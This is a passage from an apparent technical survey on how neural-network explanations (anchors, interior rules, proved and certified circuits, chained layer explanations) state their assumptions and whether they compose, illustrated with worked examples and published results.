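Peper and colleagues tested whether their confidence figure can separate familiar conditions from unfamiliar ones. In the simulated task with the target, they created unfamiliar conditions by adding a constant error to the agent's estimates. The four sets of runs without this error had confidence figures between 0.65 and 0.78, and all ten sets with it had a figure of 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the method classified all 14 sets correctly.

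These were easy cases, because even the smallest of the ten changes cut the agent's success rate from 100% to about 50%, and the largest cut it to 2.5%. The researchers excluded smaller changes because they could not establish whether those lay outside the model. There were also only fourteen cases. Even if they were a random sample, the results would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with missing up to 26% of such changes and raising a false alarm in up to 53% of unchanged conditions. Because the overall figure is the median over all the system's states, a change that affects fewer than half of them could go unnoticed.

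The test used 1,000 recorded runs from each set of conditions, and the true states. It could help a company decide whether to start a service in a new town, but it can't check an image that a car's camera has just taken.

A detector that judges single images needs a very low rate of false alarms. If a camera takes ten images a second and the detector wrongly rejects one familiar image in 1,000, it will raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. If the car brakes at every alarm, its makers will want to make the detector less sensitive, which would make it miss more unfamiliar images. Tests can help them choose a threshold, but Zheng and colleagues warn that this does not provide a formal guarantee.

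The task is much easier if engineers already know which condition matters. Now that Watson and colleagues have shown that TaxiNet does badly in the dark, engineers could use a simple light sensor to restrict it to daylight. For unidentified conditions, they might get earlier warnings from the network's neurons, but they would first have to learn which patterns of activity go with correct estimates.

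## Can an explanation of a learned part state the conditions under which it holds?

People explain a neural network's answer by pointing to something that produced it, such as the position of a star in a picture or the activity of certain neurons. An integrator can treat such an explanation as a contract, in which the guarantee is what the network will do and the assumption is the condition under which it will do it. Many explanations don't state the assumption, so the integrator can't tell whether they still apply in a new hospital or on a wet road.

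If an explanation does include a condition, its value to the integrator depends on what the condition is about:

| Condition on | Example | How an integrator can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The world | It is daylight | Inspect the place of use or fit a sensor |
| The input | The image's average brightness is above a certain value | Measure each image before the network receives it |
| The network's interior | Neuron 12 is inactive | Run the network and read the neuron |

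An integrator can show that a condition on the world or the input holds by examining the place of use and the other components. This doesn't work for a condition that neuron 12 stays inactive, because nothing outside the network corresponds to that neuron. An integrator with access to the network's interior can monitor the neuron during use, but can't work out beforehand whether images from a new camera will keep it inactive.

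### Rules about the input

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced anchors in 2018. An anchor is an if-then rule about the input, with a measured precision and coverage. For the network that had learned to tell stars from moons by their position, an anchor might be "if the shape is at the top right, the network answers 'star'". The rule's precision is how often the answer stays the same when a program varies the rest of the picture at random. Its coverage is the share of all inputs to which the rule applies, which would be 25% if the shapes were spread evenly over the four corners.

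Precision is an average over the pictures the program generated, so it has a context assumption too. A rule with 98% precision on those pictures may do worse on photographs from another camera.

Abductive explanations replace the measurement with a proof. For a given input, a solver looks for a minimal set of features whose values in that input force the output, whatever values the other features take. Suppose a model refuses a loan to anyone with an income below 20,000 and debts above 5,000. For an applicant with an income of 18,000 and debts of 7,000, these two values force a refusal, regardless of age or address.

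Such a proof doesn't depend on how often each kind of input occurs. But it has to allow for combinations of input values that never occur, which can make the condition very strict. For a photograph, the condition may have to fix the exact values of a large share of the pixels, so hardly any other photograph would satisfy it.

Both kinds of rule guarantee what the network will answer, but not that the answer is correct. If somebody puts a moon at the top right, the network answers "star", as the rule predicts. The rule is still useful because it reveals the shortcut. To conclude that the answer is correct, the integrator must add an assumption about the world, that only stars appear at the top right.

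### A rule worked by hand

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) derive rules from a network's arithmetic in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*. In the networks they study, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs. If the sum is positive, the neuron is "on" and passes the sum along; otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. Once we know which neurons are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, which makes proofs possible.

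Their example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two layers of two neurons. With the neurons named a to d, the calculation is

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

c = max(0, 0.5a − 0.2b) and d = max(0, −0.5a + 0.1b)

The network chooses class 1 if c is greater than d. The rule is that it chooses class 1 whenever a is on and b is off. This holds because when b is zero, d is zero and c is 0.5a. Since a is on, 0.5a is positive, so c is greater than d.

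Because a and b depend directly on the inputs, the pattern translates into a condition on the inputs:

x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0

Gopinath and colleagues call such a precondition, together with its postcondition, a formal contract for the network. An integrator can check it for any input without looking inside the network. For example, the input (1, −1) satisfies both parts.

The condition is sufficient but not the weakest assumption. The input (1, 0) violates it, since 1 + 0 is greater than zero. Yet c is then 0.3 and d is zero, so the network still chooses class 1. An integrator who relied on the rule would reject this input unnecessarily.

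The pattern "c is on and d is off" covers (1, 0) and every other input in class 1. But it describes the network's interior and does little more than restate the answer. To turn it into a condition on the inputs, one has to check the on/off patterns of the earlier neurons. Here there are four such patterns, two of which are compatible with c being on and d being off. With 30 earlier neurons, there could be more than a billion patterns.

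This conflict also affects larger networks. A rule about the input may cover only the example it came from and a few very similar ones. Rules about later layers cover more, but an integrator can't compare them with anything outside the network.

Interior rules are still useful for proofs. For a network used in controlling unmanned aircraft, the researchers split a proof about inputs and outputs at a pattern in a middle layer. They showed that the inputs lead to the pattern and that the pattern leads to the output, which took less computing. The pattern serves the same role as the assertion between two programs in Hoare's logic.

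### Rules about neurons

Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, present a tool that automates the search for interior rules. It runs a network on many examples, records the neurons' values in one layer, and trains a decision tree to predict a property of the output from them. Each path through the tree that leads to only one result becomes a rule. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the paper lists these three:

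| What the rule predicts | Precision on new images | Share of such cases it covers |
|---|---|---|
| A correctly recognised 2 | 94.7% | 18.4% |
| A correctly recognised 5 | 100% | 78.2% |
| A wrong answer | 80% | 30% |

None of the rules had an exception in the training data, but the rule for a 2 was wrong for about one in 19 of the new images it applied to.

The rule for a 5 had no exceptions in the new images either. It requires neuron 5 in the ten-neuron last layer to be above about 2,203 and sets upper limits for the other nine. If each neuron holds the score for one digit, as their number suggests, the rule mostly describes the network's answer. The rule can also fail, because the limit for neuron 9 is 2,664. An image that put neuron 5 at 2,300 and neuron 9 at 2,600 would satisfy the rule, but the network would read it as a 9. No such image came up in the tests.

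The rule for wrong answers could be the most useful to an integrator. Prophecy can check rules while the network is in use. Four out of five warnings from this rule would be correct, but it would miss 70% of the errors. These figures apply to images from the same source as the training data.

Prophecy can also try to prove a rule. It takes the training images that satisfy the rule and records the lowest and highest value of each pixel and each neuron in the layer. A solver searches within these limits for an input that the network would classify differently. If there is none, the rule holds throughout the region, and the limits on the pixels are a condition that an integrator can check. If the search finds a counterexample or runs out of time, Prophecy narrows the region, first to the neuron values of one example and then to that image. The last step always succeeds, but a proof about a single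 image gives no more information than running the network on it.

The proof covers only which answer the network gives. A user can ask for rules about correct answers, but the solver has no labels for unseen images, so only labelled test images can support a claim of correctness. The rules also apply to only one set of weights. If the supplier retrains the network with a new random seed, neuron 12 may respond to something else, and somebody has to derive the rules again.

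### Circuits that provably match the network

A circuit is a subset of a network's internal parts that researchers claim is responsible for a behaviour. To test this claim, they replace the activity of all the other parts with fixed values, such as zeros or averages, and check whether the output stays about the same. They usually test the circuit on a sample of inputs, so the claim has no stated assumption about other inputs.

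Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, add one. They start with three test images that the network gets right, all from the same class, and define a region around each in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. Their circuit must satisfy

|score from the circuit − score from the full network| ≤ δ

for every image in these regions, where the score is the one for the correct class. To check this, they join the circuit and the full network into one large network with a shared input. A verification program then tries to prove that the two scores never differ by more than δ. The procedure begins with the whole network and removes one part at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds.

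They compared these circuits with ones tested only on the three images:

| Network | Parts in the network | ε | Parts in ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that hold in the whole region | Parts in proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
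| Taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |

The proved circuits hold in the whole region by construction, and on average they need at most about three more parts. More than half of the ordinary circuits failed on images almost identical to those used to find them. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on sampled tests, although the networks are tiny by current standards and each proof took between 3 and 50 minutes.

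An integrator can check the assumption because it is about the input, but new images will almost never satisfy it. If the digits' pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for this dataset, an ε of 0.01 is less than three of 256 shades of grey. A second photograph of the same traffic sign will nearly always differ by more than that in at least one pixel.

Larger regions make the explanation less informative because it can end up including nearly the whole network. With an ε of 0.05, the digit circuits kept an average of 28.75 of the 31 neurons, and doubling ε to 0.01 for TaxiNet left almost all eight filters in place.

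The guarantee is also limited. The tolerance δ restricts only the score for the correct class, so another class could overtake it in the circuit but not in the network. When Hadad and colleagues instead restricted the scores of all ten digits, with a larger tolerance, the circuits grew to about 28 neurons. For TaxiNet, δ equals the network's typical error, so the circuit's estimate may differ from the network's by as much as the network's usually differs from the true value.

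A circuit's context also includes the parts of the network outside it. The researchers therefore looked for circuits whose output stays close to the network's for all the values that those parts take within the region. The usual method finds circuits by setting the other parts to zero or to their averages, and 33% to 63% of the circuits it found passed this test, depending on the network.

More than one explanation can agree perfectly with the same network. The paper illustrates this with a network that has two on/off inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of the parts are 1, and this output always equals x₂. One part copies x₂, so that part alone is a correct circuit. Another part copies x₁, and a third is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Combined by the same rule, these two also give x₂ for every input, although they share no parts with the first circuit.

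### Do the examples determine the explanation?

Explanations often depend on which examples researchers examine. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues studied neurons in the language model BERT by looking at the sentences that activated them most strongly. A neuron's top sentences could suggest one clear meaning in one dataset and a different meaning in another. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, attribute the apparent meanings to the narrow range of the datasets and to the geometry of the model's internal representations. The claim "this neuron detects X" therefore relied on an unstated assumption about the texts.

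Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to limit this dependence. Their procedure works with any method for finding circuits. It deletes each example with probability p, runs the method on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a part of the network only if the results show, with 99.9% confidence, that the method includes the part in more than a share τ of such runs. The decision is then stable under r edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example and r is

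log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For image classifiers, the researchers used 50 images per class, with p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. One edit can affect a run only if the edited image is not deleted, which happens in 40% of the runs. A part included in more than 95% of the runs is therefore still included in more than 55% after the edit.

That is a majority, but below the 95% the procedure requires. Repeating the certification on the edited images might exclude the part, or include one that had narrowly failed before. The paper's claim that the circuit "provably remains unchanged" is therefore stronger than its proof, which shows only that the majority decision stays the same.

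The procedure works on much larger networks than those in the previous experiment. For the image classifier ResNet-101, certified circuits kept 34% of the parts and recognised 95% of the images of their class. Uncertified circuits kept 70% and recognised 83%, and the full network recognised 78%. The researchers also tested ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and the small language model GPT-2 small. On three language tasks, certified circuits answered every prompt correctly with 1% to 13% of the model's internal connections, compared with 4% to 30% for uncertified ones.

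The language circuits were stable under 8 to 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts. To reach 59, the procedure deleted each prompt with 99% probability, so each run used one prompt on average. This probably worked because the prompts all follow a few templates and can easily replace one another.

On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because image classifiers get them wrong, the full ResNet-101 recognised only 7% of the images and the certified circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues take this as a sign that certification removes misleading cues. Their pictures support this to some extent, since many of the parts left out of the circuit for digital watches respond to hands and wrists. But a circuit that correctly classifies images the network gets wrong doesn't explain what the network does. The score also makes the circuits look better than they are, because each one is tested only on images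 of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles.

For an integrator, the main limitation is that the certificate assumes only a few changes to the analyst's examples, so it doesn't cover use in a new place. If a hospital with a different scanner replaces all 50 images, a certificate that permits one edit is of little help.

### How much depends on the analyst?

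The analyst's choice of settings may cause more instability than the choice of examples. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examined what happens when competent analysts study the same model with the same software but choose different settings. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was indirect object identification, a standard test. Given "Jessica and Rachel went to the garden. Rachel gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Jessica".

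Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, the values that replace the missing parts, and the measure of success. Every option came from published software. The options produced 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 yielded a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about its size and which layers matter most. A company might put this kind of claim in its technical documentation under the EU AI Act.

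Two randomly chosen combinations led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, at 41.1%, was that the behaviour depends mainly on early layers and a large circuit. The second most common, at 28.5%, was that it depends mainly on late layers and a small circuit. A typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

Part of this disagreement is about size, which analysts could settle by convention. When Mahale removed size from the claims and compared only circuits of the same size, the claims still differed in 27.1% of pairs. The rate was higher for random circuits of equal size, at 38.2%, so the nonrandom circuits contain some information.

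The set of combinations may also be too broad, since some produce circuits that a careful analyst would be unlikely to publish. A third of the circuits had just ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right only about half the time, no better than guessing between the two names. The study also covers only one model and one task, and a planned repetition on a second model had not yet been run. But even if the exact percentages change, an integrator who receives a claim about a circuit should ask which settings produced it and whether other settings give the same result.

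Fixing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts in this study, reduced the disagreement by only 0.09 percentage points, while fixing the measure of success reduced it by almost 14. Certifying circuits against changes in the examples therefore addresses one of the least important causes of disagreement in this study.

### Circuits that leave out the errors

An integrator needs an explanation most when the component goes wrong, but circuits are often least reliable in those cases. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often circuits give the same answer as the model, separately for cases where the model is right and where it is wrong. The activity outside each circuit was replaced with either averages or activity from other inputs.

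| Task and model | Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Found by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Names in program documentation, small four-layer model | Found by hand | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| The same | Found automatically | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Science questions, Gemma-2 | Found automatically, 1% of connections | 80.3% | 54.4% |

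With averages as replacements, the tested circuits for indirect objects agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly and 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. An overall average hides this difference because GPT-2 small rarely fails at the task. In one test set of 26,000 prompts, it made 225 errors, fewer than 1%. At that rate, the circuit found by hand would agree with the model on almost 99% of all prompts while failing to reproduce most of its errors.

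The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain the gap between correct answers and errors, because the gap remained for the science questions, where 38% of the examples used to find the circuit were errors. Close decisions explain some of it, since a small difference between the circuit and the model can reverse them. Among correct answers and errors that were equally close, several gaps were smaller, but those for indirect objects persisted.

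The missing causes can be at least partly recovered. In the indirect-object task, Zhang and colleagues added 63 components to the circuit found by hand. On the 26,000 prompts, its agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Neither biasing the circuit towards the wrong name nor adding 63 randomly chosen components achieved this.

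Without this addition, the circuit comes with an unstated assumption that the model's answer is right. An integrator can't check this in use, because a system that already had the right answer wouldn't need the model. The proofs by Hadad and colleagues have a similar restriction, since every region surrounds an image that the network classified correctly or, for TaxiNet, one for which its estimate had a small error.

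### Testing an explanation where the context changes

Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should treat an explanation as a scientific hypothesis. The explanation should predict the model's behaviour on new data, especially after a deliberate change that leaves the supposed mechanism intact but disables the shortcuts that could imitate it. It should also predict when the model will fail. Their position paper doesn't carry out such a test, but the marker swap in DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 study is a good example of one.

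Swapping the left-right markers on two X-rays enormously changed the output of one of those networks. The swap should hardly matter if the network recognises signs of disease in the lungs, so that explanation is wrong or seriously incomplete.

This kind of test has an advantage over the proofs about small regions because it can use changes that an integrator will encounter, such as a new scanner or a different type of marker. If the explanation's predictions hold for three scanners and fail for a fourth, the integrator has a condition on the world that a technician can check. The evidence is weaker than a proof because it comes from only a sample of each scanner's images.

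Someone still has to choose which changes to test and can easily miss one, as Zech and his co-authors at first missed the difference between two departments' scanners.

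## Do correct explanations of the parts add up to a correct explanation of the whole?

Suppose an engineer has explained a network one layer at a time, and each explanation matches its layer on nearly every test input. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the engineer would have to check before chaining the explanations together and treating the result as an explanation of the whole network.

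They treat the network as a chain of parts and the explanation as a program with one step for each part. The network passes lists of numbers from part to part, while the program works with symbols that people can read. The analyst therefore supplies two translations, one from numbers to symbols and one back. The explanation must then pass four tests, each of which may fail on at most a share ε of the inputs:

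| | One step at a time | All steps from the start |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal states** | Given the network's actual state, the step predicts the next state | Given only the input, the steps so far predict the network's state |
| **Final answer** | The step replaces its part, and the answer stays the same | The steps so far replace all the parts so far, and the answer stays the same |

The one-step tests are easier because every step of the explanation starts from the network's actual state. If step 4 gives a wrong result, step 5 still starts from the state the network reached after part 4. In a chain, step 5 starts from step 4's result, even if it is wrong.

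### How fast can errors add up?

For the internal states, one can work out how wrong the chain might be. After any step, the chain is right if it was right before that step and the step itself is right for the network's actual state. So each step can add at most ε to the share of inputs on which the chain is wrong. After n steps, that share is at most

n × ε

With 20 parts and an ε of 5%, this is 100%, so the one-step tests guarantee nothing about the chain. How bad things really are depends on where the errors fall:

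| Parts, each right on 95% of inputs | Errors on the same inputs | Independent errors | Errors on different inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 75% |
| 10 | 95% | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 95% | 36% | 0% |

These figures apply when no later step hides an earlier error. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same effect when several predictions are combined into one training label. Ten components that are each 90% accurate are still 90% accurate together if they all fail on the same problems.

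To guarantee 95% for a chain of 20 parts, an analyst who knows only the separate figures needs an ε of 0.25% for each part. By the 3/N rule for service records, that requires 1,200 error-free tests of each part. Sixty error-free tests of the whole chain would support the same claim, but they can be run only once the chain exists. An integrator who wants to know beforehand whether a combination will work has to rely on the larger number of tests on the parts.

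Even this weak bound does not hold in general for the tests that compare final answers. Palumbo and colleagues could derive it only by assuming that every part of the network is reversible, which real parts usually are not. In their example of a failure, two parts hold copies of the same information, and the explanation is wrong about both. If the analyst replaces only one part, the other copy keeps the answer right, so each replacement passes when tested alone. The mistake shows only when the analyst replaces both at once. The Therac-20's interlocks hid its software errors in a similar way. Testing every set of replacements would reveal such cases, but 20 parts have more than a million sets.

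### A network that solves logic puzzles

Palumbo and colleagues tried their tests on a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. It takes a formula such as "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)" and predicts whether some choice of true and false values makes the formula true. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network is right on 99.76% of new ones.

Their explanation has three steps. The network's first block splits the formula into clauses. In the second block, 34 neurons test the 32 possible choices of values, each neuron responding to some of them. The output layer then answers yes if any of these neurons is on.

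To see what the one-step tests miss, the researchers deliberately damaged the explanation. They replaced each clause from the first step with a random one 1% of the time, which affects nearly 10% of formulas because each has ten clauses. The table shows how often the explanation got the network's state wrong, as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval:

| Test | Clauses | Neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
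| One step, original explanation | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| From the start, original explanation | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| One step, damaged explanation | 9.4% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| From the start, damaged explanation | 9.6% | 21.2% | 3.2% |

The damage has no detectable effect after the first step in the one-step tests, but it more than doubles the errors in the final answer in the chain.

But adding up the one-step errors overstates the error in the output. For the damaged explanation, the sum is 28%, about nine times the true figure. Many earlier errors disappear at the last step, because several neurons usually respond to a formula that has a solution, and one of them is enough for a yes. This is also why the explanation can misjudge at least one of the 34 neurons for 18% of formulas and still predict the answer for almost 99%.

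A good prediction of the answer is therefore weak evidence about the parts. The researchers also tried a simpler description of the neurons, which was wrong for 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the first description. Yet the chain with the simpler description predicted the final answer better, with an error of 0.3% instead of 1.3%, so an analyst who compared only the answers would have chosen the worse description.

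Their other case was a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues explained that the network represents each number as angles, adds the angles with trigonometric identities, and picks the answer that fits best. They had published evidence similar to the one-step tests but none similar to the tests from the start. Palumbo and colleagues found that the explanation passed those too, with no mismatches, provided they treated two internal states as equal whenever the rest of the network responded to them the same way. When they instead rounded the values after the second step to one decimal place, the explanation's values were wrong for almost every input.

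### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

Tests on a sample of inputs don't establish how a network behaves on the rest. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove how accurate a network is on all its inputs. They trained 151 tiny transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

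According to the explanation, the network attends much more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Running a network on every input proves its accuracy without this explanation, but the calculation is very long. The researchers used the explanation to skip most of this calculation. Where the explanation didn't determine what a part of the network does, they assumed the worst case.

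| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the network as three separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify a minor path, with a crude limit on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

Proofs that used an understanding of the network were millions of times shorter, but they proved less. The last row shows that a guarantee can quickly disappear even though the network is as accurate as before.

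Gross and colleagues traced much of the difficulty to small unexplained remainders. The network's attention comes from multiplying several tables of numbers, each of which follows a simple pattern plus a small remainder. When the researchers simplified the tables separately and allowed for the worst combination of remainders, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, because the remainders mostly cancel in the network. If 1,000 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically about 32, but a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for 1,000. Multiplying out the tables would give the true error, but the proof would no longer be short. The researchers suspect that there is often no brief, human-readable reason why such errors cancel.

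Better explanations helped when *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to networks trained on another mathematical task. Its new explanation led to shorter proofs that guaranteed higher accuracy than those based on earlier explanations, which the paper argues were incomplete.

### From toy networks to language models

Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand for one kind of network. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to produce them from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe a model's activity at many layers with a single list of features. If the description was off by at most e at the previous layer, its error at the next layer is at most

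K × e + the new error made at this layer

where K is the most by which the layer can enlarge a difference between two inputs. The nε bound counts how often an explanation is wrong, whereas this one measures by how much. Suppose every layer adds a new error of 0.01. After ten layers the total is at most 0.02 if each layer halves differences, 0.1 if K is 1, and more than 10 if each layer doubles them.

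For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the crosscoder's bounds were informative within a single layer but not for the whole model. One source of error is that features interact. A neuron that outputs the sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative, gives 1 when it receives 3 from one feature and −2 from another. Separately, the two features would produce 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders to let a single feature dominate each neuron. Keeping only that feature then preserved 63% of what the full description recovered in the layer they tested, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The parts add up better with this training, but there is still no informative bound for the whole model.

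In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) set out to prove how closely explanations match five small language models. Researchers often explain such a model through a stand-in, a more readable network trained to imitate one layer. Ladner and Althoff calculated an upper limit on how much the layer and its stand-in could differ when words in a given sentence were replaced with synonyms. For GPT-2, the limits were large and grew in later layers. Deliberate attacks also found larger differences in later layers, so the growth was not just an effect of cautious calculation. Retraining one stand-in to lower its limit reduced it by about 90%.

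These proofs don't yet combine into a proof for the whole model. The calculation is too demanding to run on a whole model, so Ladner and Althoff worked out the range of possible inputs separately for each layer, from the model's own activity. Each layer has a guarantee, but nobody has shown that the outputs it allows stay within the input range assumed at the next layer. Replacing several layers with stand-ins at once could therefore give the later ones inputs outside the range for which the proof holds.

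The parts add up exactly if every difference between the stand-ins and the model gets its own entry in the explanation. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), researchers do this for large models, and the explanation then matches the model on the chosen prompt by construction. But the explanation then relies partly on entries that nobody understands. In one experiment the survey cites, removing such entries from the main stream of information between layers severely disrupted the model.

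Real errors may still do less harm than these bounds allow. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) inserted faults into language models and found that the early and middle layers partly corrected them. In one model, accuracy on a set of science questions stayed between 81.3% and 82.2% with a fault in any of the first 29 blocks, and was about 80.3% with a fault in one of the last three. These were simulated hardware faults, which may behave differently from the errors in an explanation. An explanation can be wrong in the same direction every time, and the next layer may not correct such an error as it would correct noise.

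### A theory of explanations that compose

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) defines what kind of explanation can be put together from its parts. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things combine, to separate how a model's components are connected from what each component computes. An explanation has to label each component in a way that agrees with its behaviour and is detailed enough for someone to reconstruct it. The label "a mathematical function" would be true of every component but too vague to reconstruct any of them.

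Many explanations may qualify, and the researchers prefer the shortest. They prove that its length in bits is at most the cost of describing the diagram and its boxes, plus the cost of translating the boxes into human terms. They illustrate the diagram's part of this sum with a small classifier that recognises two animals and two colours from 64 input values:

| Diagram | Length |
|---|---|
| One box for everything | 2,096 bits |
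| Two output boxes that share an intermediate result | 1,824 bits |
| Separate paths for animal and colour | 1,744 bits |

The separate paths are both the shortest to describe and the easiest to understand. In other cases, a more compact diagram may contain boxes that are harder to interpret. A second result is that a new diagram shortens the overall explanation when it saves at least as many bits as its harder boxes add. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and nobody can yet objectively measure how hard something is for people to understand.

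The framework is less helpful with imperfect explanations. Gauderis and colleagues allow each label to be off by up to ε and write that reconstructing the parts "necessarily recovers global behaviour". This is correct when ε is zero, but for larger values they prove no limit on the error of the whole, and the crosscoder formula shows that this error can grow with every layer.

Their comparison of existing methods is more useful to an integrator. Some methods require the explanation to match every part of the model separately, so they miss patterns spread over several parts. Others require only that the explanation match the model as a whole. These can find such patterns, but a box in the explanation may not correspond to any particular part. An integrator who wants to reuse one part elsewhere needs an explanation that matches that part, even if another explains the whole model better.

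### What happens when an explained part moves?

All these experiments left each part in the network where it was trained. The one-step error ε depends on that network, because the test feeds each part the states that earlier parts produce from a particular set of inputs. A measured ε therefore holds only for the mix of inputs used in the test. If an explanation is wrong only when a certain signal is negative, moving the part from a network where the signal is negative for 1% of inputs to one where it is negative for 50% raises ε from 1% to 50%, and an nε bound calculated from the old figure would be far too low.

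The figure can also depend on what comes after the part. In the logic network, the first step recovered practically every clause, but only if "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" counted as the same. When the researchers required the right order, the error rose from 0.004% to 85%. The neurons that follow don't depend on the order, but it would matter a great deal if somebody reused the same block to read statements such as "if x₀ then x₁". The near-perfect score therefore rests on the context assumption that the next part ignores order, which an integrator would have to find in the definition of which clauses count as the same.

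Developers recombine learned parts when they add adapters (small sets of extra weights, each trained for one task) to a shared model or merge models by averaging their weights. Even a network with only two weights, which multiplies its input by the first and then by the second, shows why knowing each part's behaviour may not be enough.

Let both weights be 1, so that the output equals the input x. One adapter adds 1 to the first weight, and the output becomes 2x. Another adds 2 to the second weight, and the output becomes 3x. Someone who studied the adapters separately might describe them as "adds x" and "adds 2x" and expect 4x from the two together. The result is 2 × 3 × x, or 6x, because the second adapter now receives 2x instead of x and so adds 4x.

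The description "adds twice whatever the second weight receives" would have remained true. When parts will be recombined, explaining a part by what it does to its own input is therefore better than explaining it by its effect on the whole network's output. This is harder in a real network, because the new input may also turn on neurons the analyst had only seen off, or turn off neurons the analyst had only seen on.

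Averaging two networks' weights can fail even when the networks behave identically. Suppose each network multiplies its input x by two weights in turn. If the weights are 2 and 0.5 in one network and 0.5 and 2 in the other, both return x, but the averaged network has two weights of 1.25 and returns about 1.56x. The error is smaller when the weights are closer. With weights of 1.1 and about 0.91, in opposite orders, the merged network is off by less than 1%. Two models trained from the same starting point are more likely to have weights this close, but the integrator can't tell whether they do from an explanation of what each model does, and has to compare the weights or test the merged model.
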